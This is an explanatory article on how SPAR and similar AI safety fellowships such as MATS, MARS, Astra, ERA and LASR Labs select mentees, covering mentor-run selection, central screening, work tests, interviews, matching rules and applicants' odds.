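# How SPAR and similar AI safety fellowships match mentees to projects through mentor-run selection

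## What SPAR is and how a project gets onto its list

The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a part-time, remote program in which people who want to study the risks of advanced AI spend three months on a research project under someone who already works in the field. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend, though SPAR's projects now also cover policy, computer security, biosecurity and the welfare of AI systems. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains people for careers in AI safety, runs SPAR twice a year. Several other organizations run similar fellowships, and the programs differ considerably in who selects applicants.

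SPAR uses mentor-run selection, in which the researcher who will supervise a project (the mentor) decides which applicants to accept (the mentees). Applicants choose projects from a public list and submit a separate application for each, often answering questions that the project's mentor wrote. The mentor sets the criteria and reads the answers. Program staff decide earlier which proposals go on the list.

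SPAR asks mentees for 5 to 20 hours a week and takes people at any stage from undergraduate study to mid-career, provided they have some relevant technical or policy background. It does not require research experience, and many mentees have none. Each round ends with Demo Day, an online conference where mentees show posters and give short talks to people from AI safety organizations. Some teams keep working together afterwards.

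### From student groups to Kairos

Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started SPAR as a program for students around the world. Its first wave had 18 projects, most in alignment research. In *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, the organizers explained that they took applications in two waves because Berkeley and Georgia Tech run on semesters and Stanford runs on quarters. SPAR was on its fifth iteration when Kairos launched and took over the program. Kairos dates from mid-2024, and SPAR named Spring 2025 as the first round under its management.

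SPAR has grown quickly since then. It offered 46 projects in Spring 2025. For Fall 2025 it advertised more than 80 projects and expected to accept over 200 mentees, and Kairos reported 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. The project count for that round is slightly uncertain, because Topaz, rebecca_baron and Covarrubias (2025), in *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, invited the public to see the work of 90 or more projects. SPAR listed 137 projects for the following round, Spring 2026, and said that round was about 50% larger. The higher Fall count fits that statement better, since 137 is about 50% more than 90 but some 70% more than 80.

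Kairos (2026) reported 6,000 applications for Fall 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept "well over 500 mentees". It gave these figures while announcing $50 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving to fund all of Kairos's programs for two years.

| Round | Projects on the list | Mentees |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 46 | – |
| Fall 2025 | 80 (90 or more at Demo Day) | 309 |
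| Spring 2026 | 137 | more than 400 |
| Fall 2026 | – | well over 500 expected |

The Spring 2026 figure for mentees comes from Kairos' *Head of SPAR*, a 2026 job advertisement that gives the size of a round as 400 or more mentees and 130 or more mentors. That is roughly three mentees per project. Staff can forecast these totals but do not control them, because each mentor decides how many people to take. The Fall 2025 round, for example, had about 50% more mentees than the 200 SPAR had forecast.

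Mentees have worked without pay for most of SPAR's history and probably still do. *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* (SPAR, 2024) describes SPAR as a "volunteer research program", and SPAR (2025) used the same words for the first round under Kairos. By Spring 2026 the program's site no longer used the word "volunteer", but the only money for mentees it mentioned was prizes, which totaled $7,000 at the previous year's Demo Day. When Kairos advertised for a head of SPAR, it listed stipends for mentors or mentees among the directions it was considering, alongside a third round each year, so it probably did not already pay stipends across the program. The plans Kairos later published for the $50 million include more staff for SPAR and looser limits on research costs but do not mention stipends. SPAR could still have changed this for Fall 2026, though the Effective Altruism Opportunities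 Board's *Mentor a SPAR Fall 2026 Research Project* still classed mentoring in that round as volunteer work.

### The proposal

Each round starts with mentors proposing projects. For Spring 2026, SPAR accepted proposals from November 5 to December 5, 2025, before any mentee could apply. It asked for three-month research projects related to making sure that "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to remake society, turns out well. Its examples included technical safety, AI welfare and "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people could lose influence over their world bit by bit as AI takes over more of its work.

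The projects a mentor may propose depend on the mentor's seniority. SPAR generally expects mentors to have as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or someone who has completed MATS, a full-time AI safety fellowship. Senior graduate students, postdocs, faculty and professionals at AI labs can propose anything in SPAR's focus areas, while junior graduate students and MATS scholars have to stay close to research they are already doing. Anyone else needs credentials that make it very clear they can lead the particular project, and undergraduates become mentors only in exceptional cases. The narrower rule for junior mentors makes sense because mentors get little supervision. A second-year student can usually tell when a mentee's result looks wrong if the project is close to their own thesis topic, but may not be able to in an unfamiliar area.

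The first requirement for a project is that it be small enough. The work must fit into three months at 5 to 20 hours a week for each mentee, with a team that the mentor is comfortable supervising. Over a thirteen-week round, that comes to 65 to 260 hours per person, which is not much for original research. A mentor with a bigger idea can narrow it or take more mentees, but a larger team needs more supervision, and the mentor has 2 to 10 hours a week for that.

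The proposal also needs a clear "theory of change", an explanation of how the research could lower the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. For example, one Spring 2026 project, from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is about monitoring AI chip production. If governments agreed to halt or limit AI development, they would need to know who was making AI chips. The project is meant to work out the details of that monitoring for any government or international body that wants them. Readers may doubt that governments will ever reach such an agreement, but the link between the research and the risk is clear enough to debate.

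SPAR first accepted biosecurity projects in Spring 2026, under slightly different rules. These projects do not have to be about AI itself, but their theory of change must address preventing or preparing for biological attacks that AI makes easier. It can address other threats too. SPAR normally excludes laboratory work because the mentees are spread across the world.

### Vetting, listing and money

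According to SPAR's *Information on being a mentor*, there was no application process for mentors in 2024. The organizers expected to host and promote every proposal, and they wrote privately to people whose projects fell outside the guidelines. Mentors had to commit at least one hour a week. By Spring 2026, staff were accepting or declining mentors, with decisions due on December 15, ten days after the deadline, and the minimum commitment had risen to two hours a week. As SPAR grew, its staff took on more of the decision about who could offer a project, while mentors kept the full control they had in 2024 over which mentees to accept.

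How strictly SPAR vets proposals is hard to judge from outside. SPAR says it did not change its admission bar for mentors between Fall 2025 and Spring 2026, so the longer list should reflect more good proposals, not a softer standard. But the same announcement gives only the number of projects on offer, and a rejection rate can't be calculated without the number of proposals. Kairos, which had three employees in January 2026, had to review at least 137 proposals between early November and mid-December while running other programs and closing out the Fall round. Given that workload, my guess is that staff at most checked each proposal against the criteria and looked at each mentor's record, which is much less than a grant panel does.

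Once staff accept a proposal, they publish it, promote it and handle most of the administration. Mentee applications for Spring 2026 opened on December 17, two days after mentors heard whether their proposals had been accepted. Staff also advise mentors on handling applications and require regular written reports from mentees once work begins. Projects can apply for grants of up to $30,000 for research expenses such as computing time and paid access to commercial AI models. These grants matter most for experimental projects, which a mentor without a lab's budget might otherwise have to drop. Kairos no longer wants to keep this spending low, and it plans to hire research managers to support newer mentors.

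### What a mentor commits to

SPAR tells mentors that they make all the decisions, from the questions in the application to the people they accept. They may take as many mentees as they like, and even after their project is listed, they may turn everyone down if they find no good match. The weekly hours of supervision begin only once a mentor has chosen someone.

Because mentors can turn down every applicant, a busy researcher who proposes a project risks only the few evenings it takes to write the proposal and read the applications. This probably helps explain how SPAR built such a long list and why some mentors propose several projects at once. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, had at least four on the Spring 2026 list, all on biosecurity. The same rule means that a listed project is open to applications but might not accept anyone.

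### Reading a listing

An entry on the list gives a title, the mentor's name and affiliation, a short summary and some topic tags. One entry from Spring 2026 is "AI survey data exploration", from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Grace has data from four iterations of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI and wants someone to look for patterns in it and publish the findings. The tags are "AI strategy", "Communications" and "Other".

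An applicant can learn from the entry that the data already exist, so the job is analysis and writing rather than survey design. Grace has not fixed a question in advance, which suggests that the mentee will have to come up with some. The results are meant for the public. The entry does not give the weekly hours, the team size or the statistical skill that Grace expects, all of which an applicant would want to know before applying.

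Other mentors give more detail. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London proposes to test whether students are turning away from subjects that AI might automate by comparing an index of each field's exposure to language models with UK university applications from 2020 to 2025. Georg Lange, an independent researcher, offers a follow-up to an earlier SPAR project, so applicants can see what the last team built. Abhay Sheshadri and Arjun Khandelwal give a general summary and refer readers to an attached proposal. Listings can also include skill keywords, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* recommends searching for terms such as "law" or "PyTorch", a software library for building neural networks.

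### Which research areas the list offers

Since mentors supply the projects, the list is also a rough record of what working researchers want help with. Pranjal Garg took this view in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), after months of applying to such programs, mostly without success. Garg collected the public offerings of SPAR, MATS, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labeled each by research theme. (SPAR lists fixed projects, while MATS lists "streams", each a mentor or group of mentors with a research area.) Garg thinks of each project as a bet and wanted to see where the field was placing its bets on new researchers.

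SPAR listed 137 projects for Spring 2026. By its own tally, about 58 dealt with alignment, with evaluations of what AI models can and will do, or with "control", which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it is trying to. About 45 were in policy and governance, about 21 in security, and 18 in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network. Biosecurity had 11, the philosophy of AI 7 and AI welfare 6. These counts add up to around 166 because one project can fall under several headings.

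Nearly all of the 18 projects in the first wave were alignment research. By Fall 2025, more than 30 of the 80-odd projects were on policy, and policy's share has stayed at about a third as the list has grown since. These counts are an imperfect guide to where new researchers end up, because a project with six mentees and a project whose mentor accepted no one each count as one.

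## How mentees apply and how mentors choose among them

SPAR applicants fill in one general application about their background and interests, then a separate application for each project they want to join. In Spring 2026, they had four weeks to complete the general application. A day before the deadline, Kairos warned that the next round would probably not come until fall.

| Spring 2026 dates | What happens |
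|---|---|
| December 17 to January 14 | Applicants choose projects and apply |
| December 17 to early February | Mentors read applications, interview people and set any work tests |
| February 2 to 6 | SPAR releases decisions |
| February 16 to May 16 | Teams do the research |

SPAR let some projects take applications until January 18, but mentors reviewed on a rolling basis and could start reading as soon as the first applications came in. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *SPAR Spring 2026*, advised people to apply early for that reason, adding that popular projects fill up fast. Someone who spent three weeks polishing an answer might have reached a mentor who was already interviewing other people. Since SPAR held its decisions until February, though, a mentor who liked an early applicant could in principle still choose a later one.

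Mentors also have more time than they once did. For the summer 2024 round, SPAR left 20 days between the mentee deadline and the start of work. The gap was 33 days in spring 2025, according to the dates SPAR gave mentors, and again in spring 2026.

### Choosing projects and answering the questions

SPAR encourages people to apply to as many projects as they have time for. Mentors judge each project application independently, so a poor answer to one mentor doesn't hurt an applicant's chances with another. In Fall 2025, people who applied to more projects were more likely to get into at least one. The extra work can be small if the projects are related. Aaron Scher, whose project on monitoring chip production came up earlier, had three projects on the Spring 2026 list, all about how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI agreement. An applicant could do most of the background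 reading once and use it for all three.

The amount of writing varies by project. One person who applied to five projects for Fall 2025 found that two had no questions of their own and the other three asked for essays. When a mentor asks no questions, applicants have only the general application in which to make their case. SPAR advises applicants to be specific on that form. A mentor learns very little from "machine learning experience", but can check or ask about a named model the applicant has trained or a named paper that changed the applicant's mind.

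SPAR wants applicants to answer every part of each project question and to explain why their solution would work. If they propose an experiment, they should explain why they would run it, what data they expect, how they would interpret the data and how the result would help AI safety.

For example, SPAR listed a Spring 2026 project from Lydia Nottingham of the University of Oxford that tests whether a language model can read the source code of a scenario and predict what it would itself do in that scenario. As an invented application question, suppose applicants were asked to propose a first experiment. A weak answer would be to ask the model for a prediction, run the scenario and see if the two agree. A better answer would run the scenario many times, because a model may behave differently each time, and would also have a second model make the same prediction from the same code. If the second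 model does just as well, the first model's accuracy is evidence that it can read code, but not that it has special knowledge of itself. Proposing that comparison would show the mentor that the applicant can think through an experiment, which a list of courses can't show.

Mentors have no common standard for judging the answers. According to SPAR, technical mentors usually look for strong coding, machine learning skills and a feel for how models behave, and policy mentors care a lot about writing. Many want something narrower, such as economics or experience with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and SPAR warns that brilliant applicants can lose out because their skills don't fit. But SPAR also reports that many past mentees got in without meeting all of a project's criteria. Mentors write the criteria before seeing who applies, and may drop one for an applicant who is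 strong in other ways.

### What mentors decide and what staff do

At SPAR, mentors alone choose their mentees, while staff handle publicity and administration. Some mentors also advertise their projects themselves. Aranguri, a research scientist at the AI company Goodfire, advertised his project on evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, in a comment on the forum LessWrong.

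The number of applications a mentor has to read varies widely by project. In Fall 2025 the most popular project drew 249 applications and the least popular drew five. At five minutes each, 249 applications take about 21 hours to read, which is more than two weeks' work even for a mentor who gives SPAR ten hours a week. A mentor with that many applications needs a quick way to narrow the pool, such as a required skill or one hard question, and will reject some good applicants as a result. A mentor with five applicants follows the same rules but can interview them all, and may be unsure whether to accept any.

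The process was somewhat different in early 2025. SPAR gave each mentor a view of their applicants in Airtable, an online database, early in the application period, and mentors could start interviewing and selecting people right away. Mentors wrote to candidates about interviews and acceptances unless they asked staff to do it. Staff also offered to help screen applicants "if needed". SPAR no longer listed screening when it described its help to mentors for Spring 2026. That may only be a change of wording, but the list of projects had roughly tripled in a year, and a small staff could not have read applications for many of the 137 projects.

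Mentees applied differently in early 2025 as well. They selected several projects in a single application, and SPAR told them to be ready to interview or accept a place at short notice. They could accept more than one project. SPAR set no official limit, but an organizer would contact anyone whose projects totaled more than 30 hours a week to check that they could sustain the workload. It is less clear whether mentees can still do this, but SPAR's figures for Fall 2025 give the chance of matching with "at least one mentor", which suggests that a person could still match with two.

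### Interviews and work tests

Written answers are easy to collect, but they show only what an applicant can produce at home with unlimited help. A mentor who wants to know more can interview applicants or give them a work test, which is a task of limited scope that resembles the research.

The Fall 2025 applicant with five applications had two 30-minute interviews, each with a mentor. Both were about the project and the applicant's written answers to the mentor's questions, which had also helped the applicant get the interview. Discussing those answers is useful because someone who copied an experiment's design usually can't explain why the obvious alternative was rejected, as the person who designed it could.

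In *Honest take on AI safety programs*, a rejected applicant describes a work test that Aranguri set for SPAR, based on his research into "logit diff amplification". A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. Researchers can compare the scores from two versions of a model, for example before and after extra training, and exaggerate the difference between them. Behavior that the training made only slightly more common then appears often enough to study. Aranguri suggested that applicants try the method on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

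The test would let Aranguri see whether someone could pick up an unfamiliar method and do something new with it, which is much of what a mentee does in the first month. The applicant doesn't say how long it took, but running models and writing up the results could easily fill a weekend, and a task that open-ended favors people with free time. Aranguri rejected the applicant, who kept working on the idea and got a paper on it into a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. This outcome may be unusual, since people who spent a weekend on the test and got nothing from it are less likely to write about it.

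According to the same post, other mentors in AI safety programs ask applicants to build a toy version of the project. This tests a more basic skill, turning a research idea into working code. Policy projects could use the same approach. Jérémy Andréoletti of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab offered a Spring 2026 project to write one-page explainers on AI security for French decision makers, and the natural work test would be to write one. It would take the applicant an afternoon to write and the mentor three minutes to read.

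### How well these methods predict performance

Personnel psychologists usually express how well a selection method predicts job performance as a correlation, which is 0 if the scores are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of research, the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of any method they compared. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The estimates were 0.33 for work samples, the psychologists' name for work tests, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews, which are closer to an ordinary conversation.

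If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will be better at the job about 64% of the time when the correlation is 0.42, 61% when it is 0.33 and 56% when it is 0.19. Guessing would be right half the time, and even the best method is wrong for about one pair in three.

Researchers dispute the exact figures. Employers can only measure the performance of people they hired, and those people tend to have similar scores, which makes a method look less predictive than it would be across all applicants. Researchers adjust the correlations upward to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, and some psychologists replied that Sackett's team adjusted too little.

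A bigger problem for SPAR is that this research is about ordinary jobs, where a supervisor typically rates people on work they do every day. A SPAR mentee spends three months, part-time, on a question that may not have a good answer, and many have never done research before. The difference between 0.42 and 0.33 is therefore no reason for a mentor to replace a work test with an interview. The gap between the two kinds of interview is larger and easier to act on. A mentor with six finalists can ask them all the same four questions and score each answer before comparing people. The Fall 2025 interviews seem to have been based on each applicant's own essays, which is a good way to check whether the applicant did the thinking but makes applicants harder to compare.

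### Using AI to write an application

SPAR's advice for applicants contains no rule on using AI. Mentors write the questions and judge the answers, so each can set their own rule, and someone who applies to six projects could find that each mentor views AI use differently.

Google has a similar problem with Summer of Code, a program in which newcomers contribute to open-source software, guided by the organizations that maintain it. Google's *Guidance for GSoC Contributors using AI tooling in GSoC 2026* lets each organization set its own rules on AI use but asks all of them to state their expectations clearly. Some organizations ban AI even for writing the proposal. SPAR could easily make expectations clear too by adding a line about AI use to each project's listing.

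The rejected applicant who took Aranguri's test thinks, reasonably, that it's fine to use a language model to get through the background papers faster, as long as the applicant also checks the papers for details the model missed. Having it write the whole application defeats the purpose, in their view, because the reading and thinking are what still benefit an applicant after a rejection.

Current AI models can write a competent answer to most essay questions, so mentors can learn much less from fluent prose than they could a few years ago. Details about what the applicant has done still help, as does a live conversation about the essay. Banning AI makes less sense for a work test. AI safety researchers use AI for their own coding and reading, so a mentor who forbids it may select for a skill the project doesn't need. It would be more useful to allow it and ask the applicant to explain the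 result.

### A mistaken rejection

A mentor's choice counts only if SPAR records it and sends the applicant an offer. In Fall 2025 this process seems to have failed at least once. The applicant with the two interviews received an email rejecting them from every project. Both mentors then contacted the applicant to ask whether SPAR had accepted them, and were surprised to hear that it hadn't. The applicant attributed this to a misunderstanding about the selection mechanism, but didn't say who had misunderstood it. They were able to join the program after talking to Kairos.

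This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish the cause. There may have been a step between the mentor's decision and the offer that the mentors didn't know about. *Honest take on AI safety programs* mentions SPAR as a program where good applicants can end up without a place because a matching algorithm works from ranked preferences. If SPAR did use rankings that round, a mentor might well have thought that ranking someone highly meant accepting them. But SPAR tells mentors that they decide whom to accept, which doesn't fit well with this explanation, and a single sentence from a rejected applicant is weak evidence for an algorithm.

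The way SPAR sends out decisions probably matters more. In early 2025, mentors by default wrote to the people they had accepted, so they would almost certainly notice if an offer had not gone out. By Fall 2025 an applicant could get a single email covering all their projects, and in Spring 2026 SPAR announced on its website that it would send out mentee decisions by the end of the day. Central emails are better for the many people who get rejected, since they don't have to wait for a busy mentor to write, but a mentor may not find out about a mistake without asking.

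Programs where staff do more of the screening also make such mistakes. The same applicant describes one that invited everybody to the second stage and withdrew most of the invitations an hour later. SPAR could guard against such mistakes with little effort by showing each mentor the final list of people getting offers before any rejections go out.

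## How MATS and other programs divide the choice between staff and mentors

MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, screens applicants centrally before mentors review them. It is full-time, lasts about 12 weeks and is mostly in person, in Berkeley and London. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows receive $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus travel, housing, office space and weekday meals. SPAR can let mentors take as many mentees as they like because an extra remote, unpaid mentee costs little. MATS has to limit places because it pays for everyone it admits.

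MATS staff first influence which fellows are selected when they choose the mentors. Before the Winter 2024–25 round, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to accept only 80. Staff therefore had to decide who would mentor and how many fellows each mentor would get. They wanted to base those decisions on what a range of experts thought of each research direction.

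### The Winter 2027 admissions round

Applications for the newest MATS round, which starts in January, closed on September 6, 2026. Applicants began with a general application and chose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as Empirical (machine learning experiments), Biosecurity, and Policy and Governance. They wrote two answers of about 200 to 600 words, named two references and took a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Some tracks asked a few additional questions.

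In the Empirical track, applicants who passed the general application took one or two standardized assessments. These covered coding and "research taste" (the judgment to pick good questions and sensible experiments). The coding part took three to five hours. Only applicants who did well enough could apply to streams. In the other six tracks, applicants went straight from the general application to streams. MATS also contacted some candidates' references at this point.

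Applicants could apply to any number of streams within their tracks. They answered each stream's questions and ranked the streams. Mentors then read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS combined the two sets of rankings and sent each successful applicant one offer.

Staff therefore decide who can mentor, how many places there are, which common tests to use and which applicants reach the mentors. They also run the final match. Mentors decide what else to ask of those applicants, which ones to rank and in what order. A MATS mentor chooses from a pool that staff have already narrowed, while a SPAR mentor does all the selection.

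*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a similar process for Autumn 2026, which ended with the applicant joining the stream run by OpenAI's safety team. The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on a coding test, apparently a low score, but still reached the mentors. Eight of the nine streams rejected the applicant. OpenAI's stream held a single 25-minute interview, in which the applicant presented a paper received the day before and then discussed research ideas. People in that round had about a week to complete both the tests and the stream questions. MATS has since put the Empirical tests first, so anyone who fails them no longer has to write the essays.

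### How much central screening decides

Central screening is new at MATS. In 2025 each stream had its own application, and MATS told applicants that mentors would judge them mainly on that application. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data, describes Summer 2026 as the first round with centralized review, though it also mentions partly centralized review in the previous round.

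*B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, a page of the same analysis, reports that of 2,203 applicants for Summer 2026, 804 reached the mentors, who ranked 189, and 126 received offers. So 1,399 people left the process before the mentors' review and 615 during it. Another page of the analysis gives 1,059 as the number who reached the mentors, but on either count more people left during the central stages than during the mentors' review.

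Language models did much of this screening. One removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum bar, and language models then graded the rest using written scoring guides. For the Empirical track, the overall score was 50% research skills, 35% technical execution and 15% soft skills. The research score also depended on how close an applicant's experience was to the streams they had picked. Directly relevant experience counted in full, experience in a neighboring field counted for 85%, and distant experience for 60%. An economist and an interpretability researcher with equally good research records could therefore get quite different scores, whereas a SPAR mentor who wanted an economist could ignore the difference in fields. MATS may have changed the formula since.

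Staff made some exceptions, and the results suggest the formula missed people mentors wanted. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, also part of the analysis, looks at 14 applicants who missed the cutoff but advanced because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test. Mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had passed in the normal way. The groups are small, but this is some evidence that the formula gave coding less weight than mentors did.

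Mentors had more freedom under the older system to consider people who hadn't applied to them. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports getting a work test from a MATS mentor they had never applied to, who apparently thought they were a good fit.

### Streams and projects

SPAR applicants usually know the task before they apply, while MATS applicants usually get a project later. MATS lets each stream decide how to assign projects. In the Autumn 2026 Anthropic stream, researchers pitched projects at the start of the program, and fellows had about a week to try some out before submitting their preferences. The stream assigned projects from week 2. Whoever had pitched a project became its main mentor, so fellows could arrive without knowing whom they would work for. A stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigned the direction and let fellows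 choose how to pursue it, while two biosecurity streams offered a short list of projects to discuss.

A SPAR mentor can therefore ask whether someone is able to do one particular task, while a MATS mentor often has to guess how useful someone will be on a task nobody has chosen yet. That probably explains why the Autumn 2026 fellow found that the most common request in stream questions was for a research direction. Not having a set task also makes general tests more reasonable at MATS than at SPAR, where one project needs a lawyer and the next needs someone who can train models.

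### Neel Nanda's work task

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs his own admissions process within MATS and selects mainly by a long work task. Under the most recent detailed instructions, from August 2025 for the Winter 2026 round, applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They then send a write-up with a summary, for which they get up to two more hours. Nanda says in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that his ideal application teaches him something new, states a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains the results clearly.

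About 32 people then enter a paid, five-week online trial. They prepare part-time for three weeks and spend the last two on a full-time research sprint in pairs. About eight continue to the 12-week program, and Nanda bases that choice largely on the sprint.

A mentor can learn far more from two full-time weeks of research, roughly 80 hours, than from a 25-minute interview, though working in pairs makes it harder to tell who did what. The sprint can also help other mentors find fellows. In an earlier round, five people who did not continue with Nanda found other MATS mentors through it. Arthur Conmy, a former Nanda scholar who now works at Anthropic and mentors at MATS, says on his MATS stream page that he will interview people from the sprint whom Nanda doesn't take.

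Nanda strongly recommends that applicants use language models for both writing and coding, because he wants to see how they perform with the tools they would have as researchers, but he rejects write-ups that read like "LLM slop". MATS, by contrast, generally prohibits applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a form or work test explicitly allows it. It checks for this and may disqualify applicants who break the rule.

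In Summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the regular MATS process. Fourteen of them scored below the central cutoff, which shows that someone can win a place in Nanda's trial and still fail a general screen. Streams ranked eight of those 14 anyway, but some or all of these rankings may have come from Nanda himself, so they don't show that other mentors disagreed with the score.

For that round, Nanda kept the same plan of 32 people in the trial and eight in the full program. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives a deadline of December 23, while the other streams were not due to open until late December. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* also lists Nanda as a Winter 2027 mentor, though the task may have changed by then.

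### MARS, Astra, ERA and LASR Labs

Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), run by the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, is similar to SPAR but has an extra screening stage. Teams meet in person for a week and otherwise work remotely. In its 2025 call for mentors, MARS named SPAR as the most similar program and said that mentors would decide whom to work with. For the round that began in December 2025, applicants first had to pass a general stage. According to the Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, they then had a week for the next stage, which could include an asynchronous interview and applications to individual mentors, each taking up to two hours. Mentors could follow up with interviews or tests. For summer 2026, the Cambridge AI Safety Hub advertised more than 20 projects in advance.

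Astra, a full-time fellowship of about six months at Constellation in Berkeley, uses different selection steps for different fields. It calls each field a "stream", which is more like a MATS track. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* lists an initial screening, a coding test with a referral check, work tests and an interview. Its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* says that applicants go from the initial screening to work tests or writing samples for particular mentors. A common coding test makes sense for empirical work because everyone has to write Python, while policy mentors have less in common. Constellation doesn't say whether staff or mentors make the final choice of fellows. Empirical fellows hear project pitches when the program starts, then settle on a project with their mentor.

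ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, accepts people before it finds them mentors. It reviews an application form, holds two rounds of interviews and contacts references. After acceptance, a research manager on ERA's staff picks a mentor to suit the fellow's goals and research ideas. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the program will consider fellows' suggestions but doesn't promise anyone a specific mentor. Mentors therefore seem to have no formal say in who gets in, although many of the research managers have been ERA mentors or may become mentors. This works because an ERA mentor advises on the fellow's project, whereas a SPAR mentor wants help with their own.

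LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, puts people in teams of three or four who write a paper with a supervisor. In an earlier summer round, applicants filled in a form, took a technical test and had an interview. Applications closed on April 24, but LASR Labs' deadline for choosing mentors was May 24, so people had to apply before they could know which supervisors and projects would be available. LASR Labs sent offers on May 31.

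| Program | What one applies to | Who screens first | Who decides | When the project is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Named projects | The mentor | The mentor | Before applying |
| MARS | The program, then individual mentors | Program staff | The mentor | Usually before applying to the mentor |
| MATS, most streams | Tracks, then streams | MATS, partly by common tests | Mentors rank, staff match | Usually early in the program |
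| MATS, Nanda's stream | The stream | Nanda, by work task | Nanda, after a trial | During the program |
| Astra, empirical | A broad field | Constellation | Not stated | Start of the program |
| LASR Labs | The program | LASR Labs | Probably LASR Labs | After applying |
| ERA | The program | ERA | ERA | Develops after acceptance |

### When two mentors want the same person

Mentors who choose independently will sometimes choose the same person. Suppose mentors X and Y each have one place, and both rank applicant A above B and B above C. A prefers to work with X.

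If the mentors make offers separately, both make one to A, who takes a few days to choose X. Y then makes an offer to B. If B is still available, A works with X and B with Y. But B has heard nothing in the meantime and may have accepted a place in another program, in which case Y gets C. Y could try to avoid this by guessing that A prefers X and making the first offer to B, but if the guess is wrong, Y loses the chance to work with A. In a program that lets people take two projects, as SPAR did in early 2025, A might accept both offers, leaving no place for B or C.

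If staff collect everyone's rankings before making offers, they can see that both mentors want A and that A prefers X. They can then send A an offer from X and B an offer from Y on the same day. Nobody has to wait or guess, although this creates no extra places and the result is the same if B would have waited anyway.

With a hundred mentors, staff need a rule for matching them with applicants. The best-known one is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each mentor provisionally keeps the applicants they like best, up to the number of places, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A mentor can drop someone they were keeping for a later applicant they prefer. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the provisional choices become final. Gale and Shapley proved that the result is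 always stable, meaning that no applicant and mentor would both prefer each other to what they got.

MATS says only that its final matching process uses rankings from both mentors and applicants, a description that fits many matching rules. It used to give applicants more of the choice. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes a 2024 applicant who interviewed with 12 mentors and was acceptable to five. Mentors sent their rankings to staff, who invited the top applicants and then made more offers as some declined. In advice for the Winter 2026 round, MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* still said that applicants wanted by several mentors had been able to choose between them in the past. Staff would also consider whether one mentor was much keener than another. By Winter 2027, an applicant wanted by several mentors received a single offer.

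In Summer 2026, 108 people accepted offers. *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, another page of the unsigned analysis, reports that 40 of them joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Another 18 joined a stream that wasn't on their list, often because they hadn't submitted a list. These numbers don't measure how good the matching was, because an applicant's first-choice stream may not have wanted them.

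The single offer does have a drawback for applicants. In the Winter 2027 process, they ranked streams when they applied, before any interviews. The 2024 applicant learned in interviews that some mentors' current interests had nothing to do with their published work, which could change a ranking. Unless MATS lets applicants revise their lists after interviews, they may be committing to a ranking based on research the mentor no longer does.

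## What the two arrangements cost, whom they admit and what follows

### An applicant's odds at SPAR

An applicant's chances at SPAR depend heavily on which projects they choose. SPAR accepted 309 mentees across about 80 projects in Fall 2025, roughly four per project. If every mentor took four people, the mentor who received 249 applications would have accepted 1.6% of them, and the mentor who received five would have accepted 80%. The real rates could be quite different, since a popular mentor may take a larger team and a mentor with five applicants may take nobody.

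SPAR also published the share of applicants who got into at least one project, grouped by how many projects they applied to. If every application has the same chance p of success and the results are independent, someone who sends n applications gets at least one acceptance with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to SPAR's figure for n applications gives a rough estimate of p.

| Project applications sent | Got into at least one project | Number assumed | Implied chance per application |
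|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% | 1.5 | 8.9% |
| 3–5 | 20% | 4 | 5.4% |
| 6–10 | 33% | 8 | 4.9% |

People who apply widely may write worse applications, but the implied chance would fall even if they didn't, because one person's results aren't independent. If one mentor rejects an applicant for weak coding, the applicant will probably have the same problem with the next. Suppose a third of applicants have a 25% chance with each mentor and the rest have a 1% chance, however many applications they send. The three groups would then have acceptance rates of 13%, 25% and 35%, fairly close to what SPAR reported. In this example, a strong applicant's chance would rise from 35% to 90% if they sent eight applications instead of one or two, and a weak applicant's would rise from 1.5% to 8%.

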